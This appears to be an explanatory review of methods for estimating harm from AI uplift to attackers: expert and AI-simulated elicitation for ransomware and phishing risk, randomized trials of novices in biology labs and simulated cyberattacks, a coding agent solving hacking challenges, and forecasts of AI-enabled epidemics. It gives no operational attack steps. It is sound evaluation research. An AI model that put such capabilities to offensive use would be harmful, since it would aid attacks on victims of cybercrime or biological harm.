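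The researchers then ask how AI would change each factor. They use two benchmarks: CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. They rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark. For each of these tasks, an expert imagines attackers with a model that can solve that task and every easier one, and estimates the factor's new value. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A scenario with ten factors and five tasks per factor requires 50 such judgements from each expert.

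Suppose an expert thinks that a model able to solve the third BountyBench task would raise the number of groups from 10 to 12, the attacks per group from 200 to 220, and the chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, with no change in the damage per attack. Annual damage would be 12 × 220 × 0.08 × $0.8 million ≈ $169 million. AI would account for $67 million of this, because the other $102 million would have occurred without it.

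The inputs are all uncertain, so the researchers combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times and records the distribution of the results. Each result uses only one expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor contributes some very high results.

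### What the $103 million stands for

For the ransomware scenario, the simulation gives these annual totals:

| What the attackers' model can do | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in October 2025 (55% on CyBench, 12.5% on BountyBench) | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

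The middle column gives the mode of the simulated totals, the value around which they cluster most densely. The expected damage is their mean, which a few very large totals raise far above the mode. If the totals are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the percentiles in the first row imply a mean of about $450 million.

Readers also cannot check the total by multiplying the modes of its parts. Multiplying the nine steps' modes at current scores gives an 11% chance that an attack succeeds, but the mode of the simulated chance is 1.6%. Murray and colleagues warn that combining modes across factors is statistically unsound.

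For the same reason, the $103 million shouldn't be compared with the $102 million baseline, which comes from multiplying best guesses together. Murray and colleagues compare the means and find that current AI raises the risk in this scenario, whereas comparing $103 million with $102 million would suggest that AI had made almost no difference.

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. That range expresses uncertainty about average annual damage, so the damage in a particular year could fall outside it even if the estimate is right. Although the two rows' ranges overlap heavily, the increase between them may not be negligible. Uncertainty about the number of criminal groups, for example, affects both rows, and much of it would cancel out in a ratio. A range for that ratio would be more useful to someone deciding how to respond to better models.

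Dollars have advantages as a unit. They have a true zero, so one loss can be meaningfully described as twice another, and a company can compare the damage a safeguard prevents with what the safeguard costs. But a certain loss of $1 million has the same expected value as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds some amount. Their models also leave out psychological and physical harm, which matter when the target is a hospital or a power station.

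### Human and simulated experts

All the figures in the table come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked only on this ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Claude's simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared with those of the human experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human values, their total would be an eighth of the human total. The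 human experts did estimate a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The table may therefore understate the risk, as Murray and colleagues accept.

The human answers aren't a reliable standard either. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult.

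AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by hobbyists. It lowered the estimate for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the decrease came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

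For quantities, the mean of the fitted distribution is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline for a quantity runs from 1 to 15, with 2 as the most likely value. Its mean is (1 + 8 + 15) / 6 = 4. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 2.5 but narrows the range to 1 to 5, the mean falls to (1 + 10 + 5) / 6 ≈ 2.7. AI then appears to reduce the damage even though the most likely value has risen.

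Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That seems too generous for comparisons between scenarios, because narrow ranges can lower some estimates more than others. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### Where the conversion can fail

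Each factor is estimated from a single benchmark, and some factors are only weakly related to the benchmark used. The estimate of ransom size depends on CyBench because some CyBench exercises involve cryptography, although Murray and colleagues doubt that either benchmark is closely related to ransom payments. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet hobbyist phishing shows the largest increase at current scores. That result must come mostly from what the simulated experts already believed about AI and emails.

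Using two benchmarks for each factor would raise the number of judgements from five to 25, because the experts would have to consider every combination of tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating a few underlying abilities from many benchmarks instead. They also propose changing the benchmark used for a factor to see how much the experts' estimates change.

Experts use their judgement to convert test scores into dollars, and no market or experiment sets the conversion rate. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry has long used expert estimates where data are scarce, and that critics can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree. They also argue that numbers are easier to refute than words. For example, if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses barely change, something is wrong with the model.

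This is fair for a tenfold increase, but a twofold increase in one kind of attack would be hard to detect. In surveys that Murray and colleagues cite, average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in another. The researchers want to test simulated experts on questions with known answers, which would at least show whether the simulated experts' forecasts can be trusted at all.

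The conversion also stops working once models solve the hardest tasks. Two models that solve everything get the same damage estimate, even if one can do far more than the other. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that still had room for improvement in 2025, but OpenAI's models have since reached the ceiling on similar exercises. A harder benchmark would need a new set of judgements, and collecting them from human experts in two rounds takes weeks or months.

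The estimates also leave out defences and safeguards, because the scenarios assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that determined people can still get past most safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would be easy to include but would itself need an estimate.

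### Novices in a biology laboratory

Randomized trials of people working with and without AI can replace some of these judgements with measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for what such trials measure, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who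 assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are therefore consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

Success was much rarer than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

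The AI group did better than the other group on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

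Benchmark scores had suggested a larger effect. One of the trial's co-authors, in a post for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the trial before its results were known:

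| Forecasters (median) | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, even though they knew the most about the work. This is a reason for caution about SaferAI's method, which depends on similar judgements by specialists. However, one trial with small groups of forecasters can't show that specialists are generally worse at forecasting.

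AI helps novices much more with answering questions than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on novices who worked on biology benchmarks at a computer. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those who had only the internet. AISI found a similarly large effect on written protocols. The trials differ in their participants and models, but together they suggest that the weakest step is the one from good written advice to success in the lab.

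Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Some of the required skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Alternatively, the participants may have used the models badly, since four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

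Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help more. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to find themselves.

### Cyberattacks with a chatbot and with an agent

A trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation, found a similar pattern in hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people of varying skill to complete three simulated attacks. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points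 among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

The models' safeguards stayed on during this trial, and half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. The result may therefore understate what an attacker with an unrestricted model could achieve.

The result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

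The follow-up did not test novices, so it doesn't show how many would succeed. But once an agent does the whole task, the user's skill matters much less, so the gap between a model's benchmark score and its usefulness to a novice should shrink. That gap will probably last longer in biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work. The simulated targets also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include them.

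### Using trials to calibrate benchmarks

Trials are too slow to run for every model. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the biology trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The co-author's post for METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run in between. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly proposes using large, rigorous studies of people to derive benchmarks that testers can use at scale.

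Cost is a smaller obstacle to running trials than it seems. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Once researchers have recruited the participants, they can add another model to the trial fairly easily.

One trial gives only one point on the curve that relates benchmark scores to success. Participants in the biology trial could also switch between models, so the trial doesn't show whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps more. Testing that would require assigning different models to different groups, and each group would need hundreds of people if success stayed as rare as it was in 2025. Measuring intermediate steps would reduce the number of people needed, provided that progress on those steps predicts success.

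Such studies are also harder to run when the attacker of concern is more skilled. Researchers can recruit novices through advertisements, but they can't realistically measure how much AI helps a foreign intelligence service. Murray and colleagues make this point in defence of expert estimates, and add that trials can only test existing models.

### From success in a trial to an epidemic

Even a precise trial result has to be converted into an estimate of harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial results.

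The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did. Their median forecast was 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%, although AI had made success five times as likely. In SaferAI's formula, multiplying the probability of success by five would multiply the damage by five. The forecast and the formula are compatible if novices account for only part of the risk. For example, if novices like those in the trial accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, multiplying that third by five would raise the total to 0.7%.

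The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier study in which 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000).

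Forecasters disagree too much for anyone to rely on such a figure. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers. They may have converged because they were better informed, but they may also have moved towards the group, and there have been too few large outbreaks to tell which.

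Cybercrime offers more outcomes to learn from. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts linked to misuse of its models and classified the attackers' methods with MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack steps that SaferAI also uses. Researchers could use such records to see which steps attackers use AI for, and so test some of the experts' assumptions, but the records include only the misuse that Anthropic detected. To calculate a rate like Waymo's, researchers would also need to know how many attacks succeeded, what the victims lost, and how similar attackers fared without AI.
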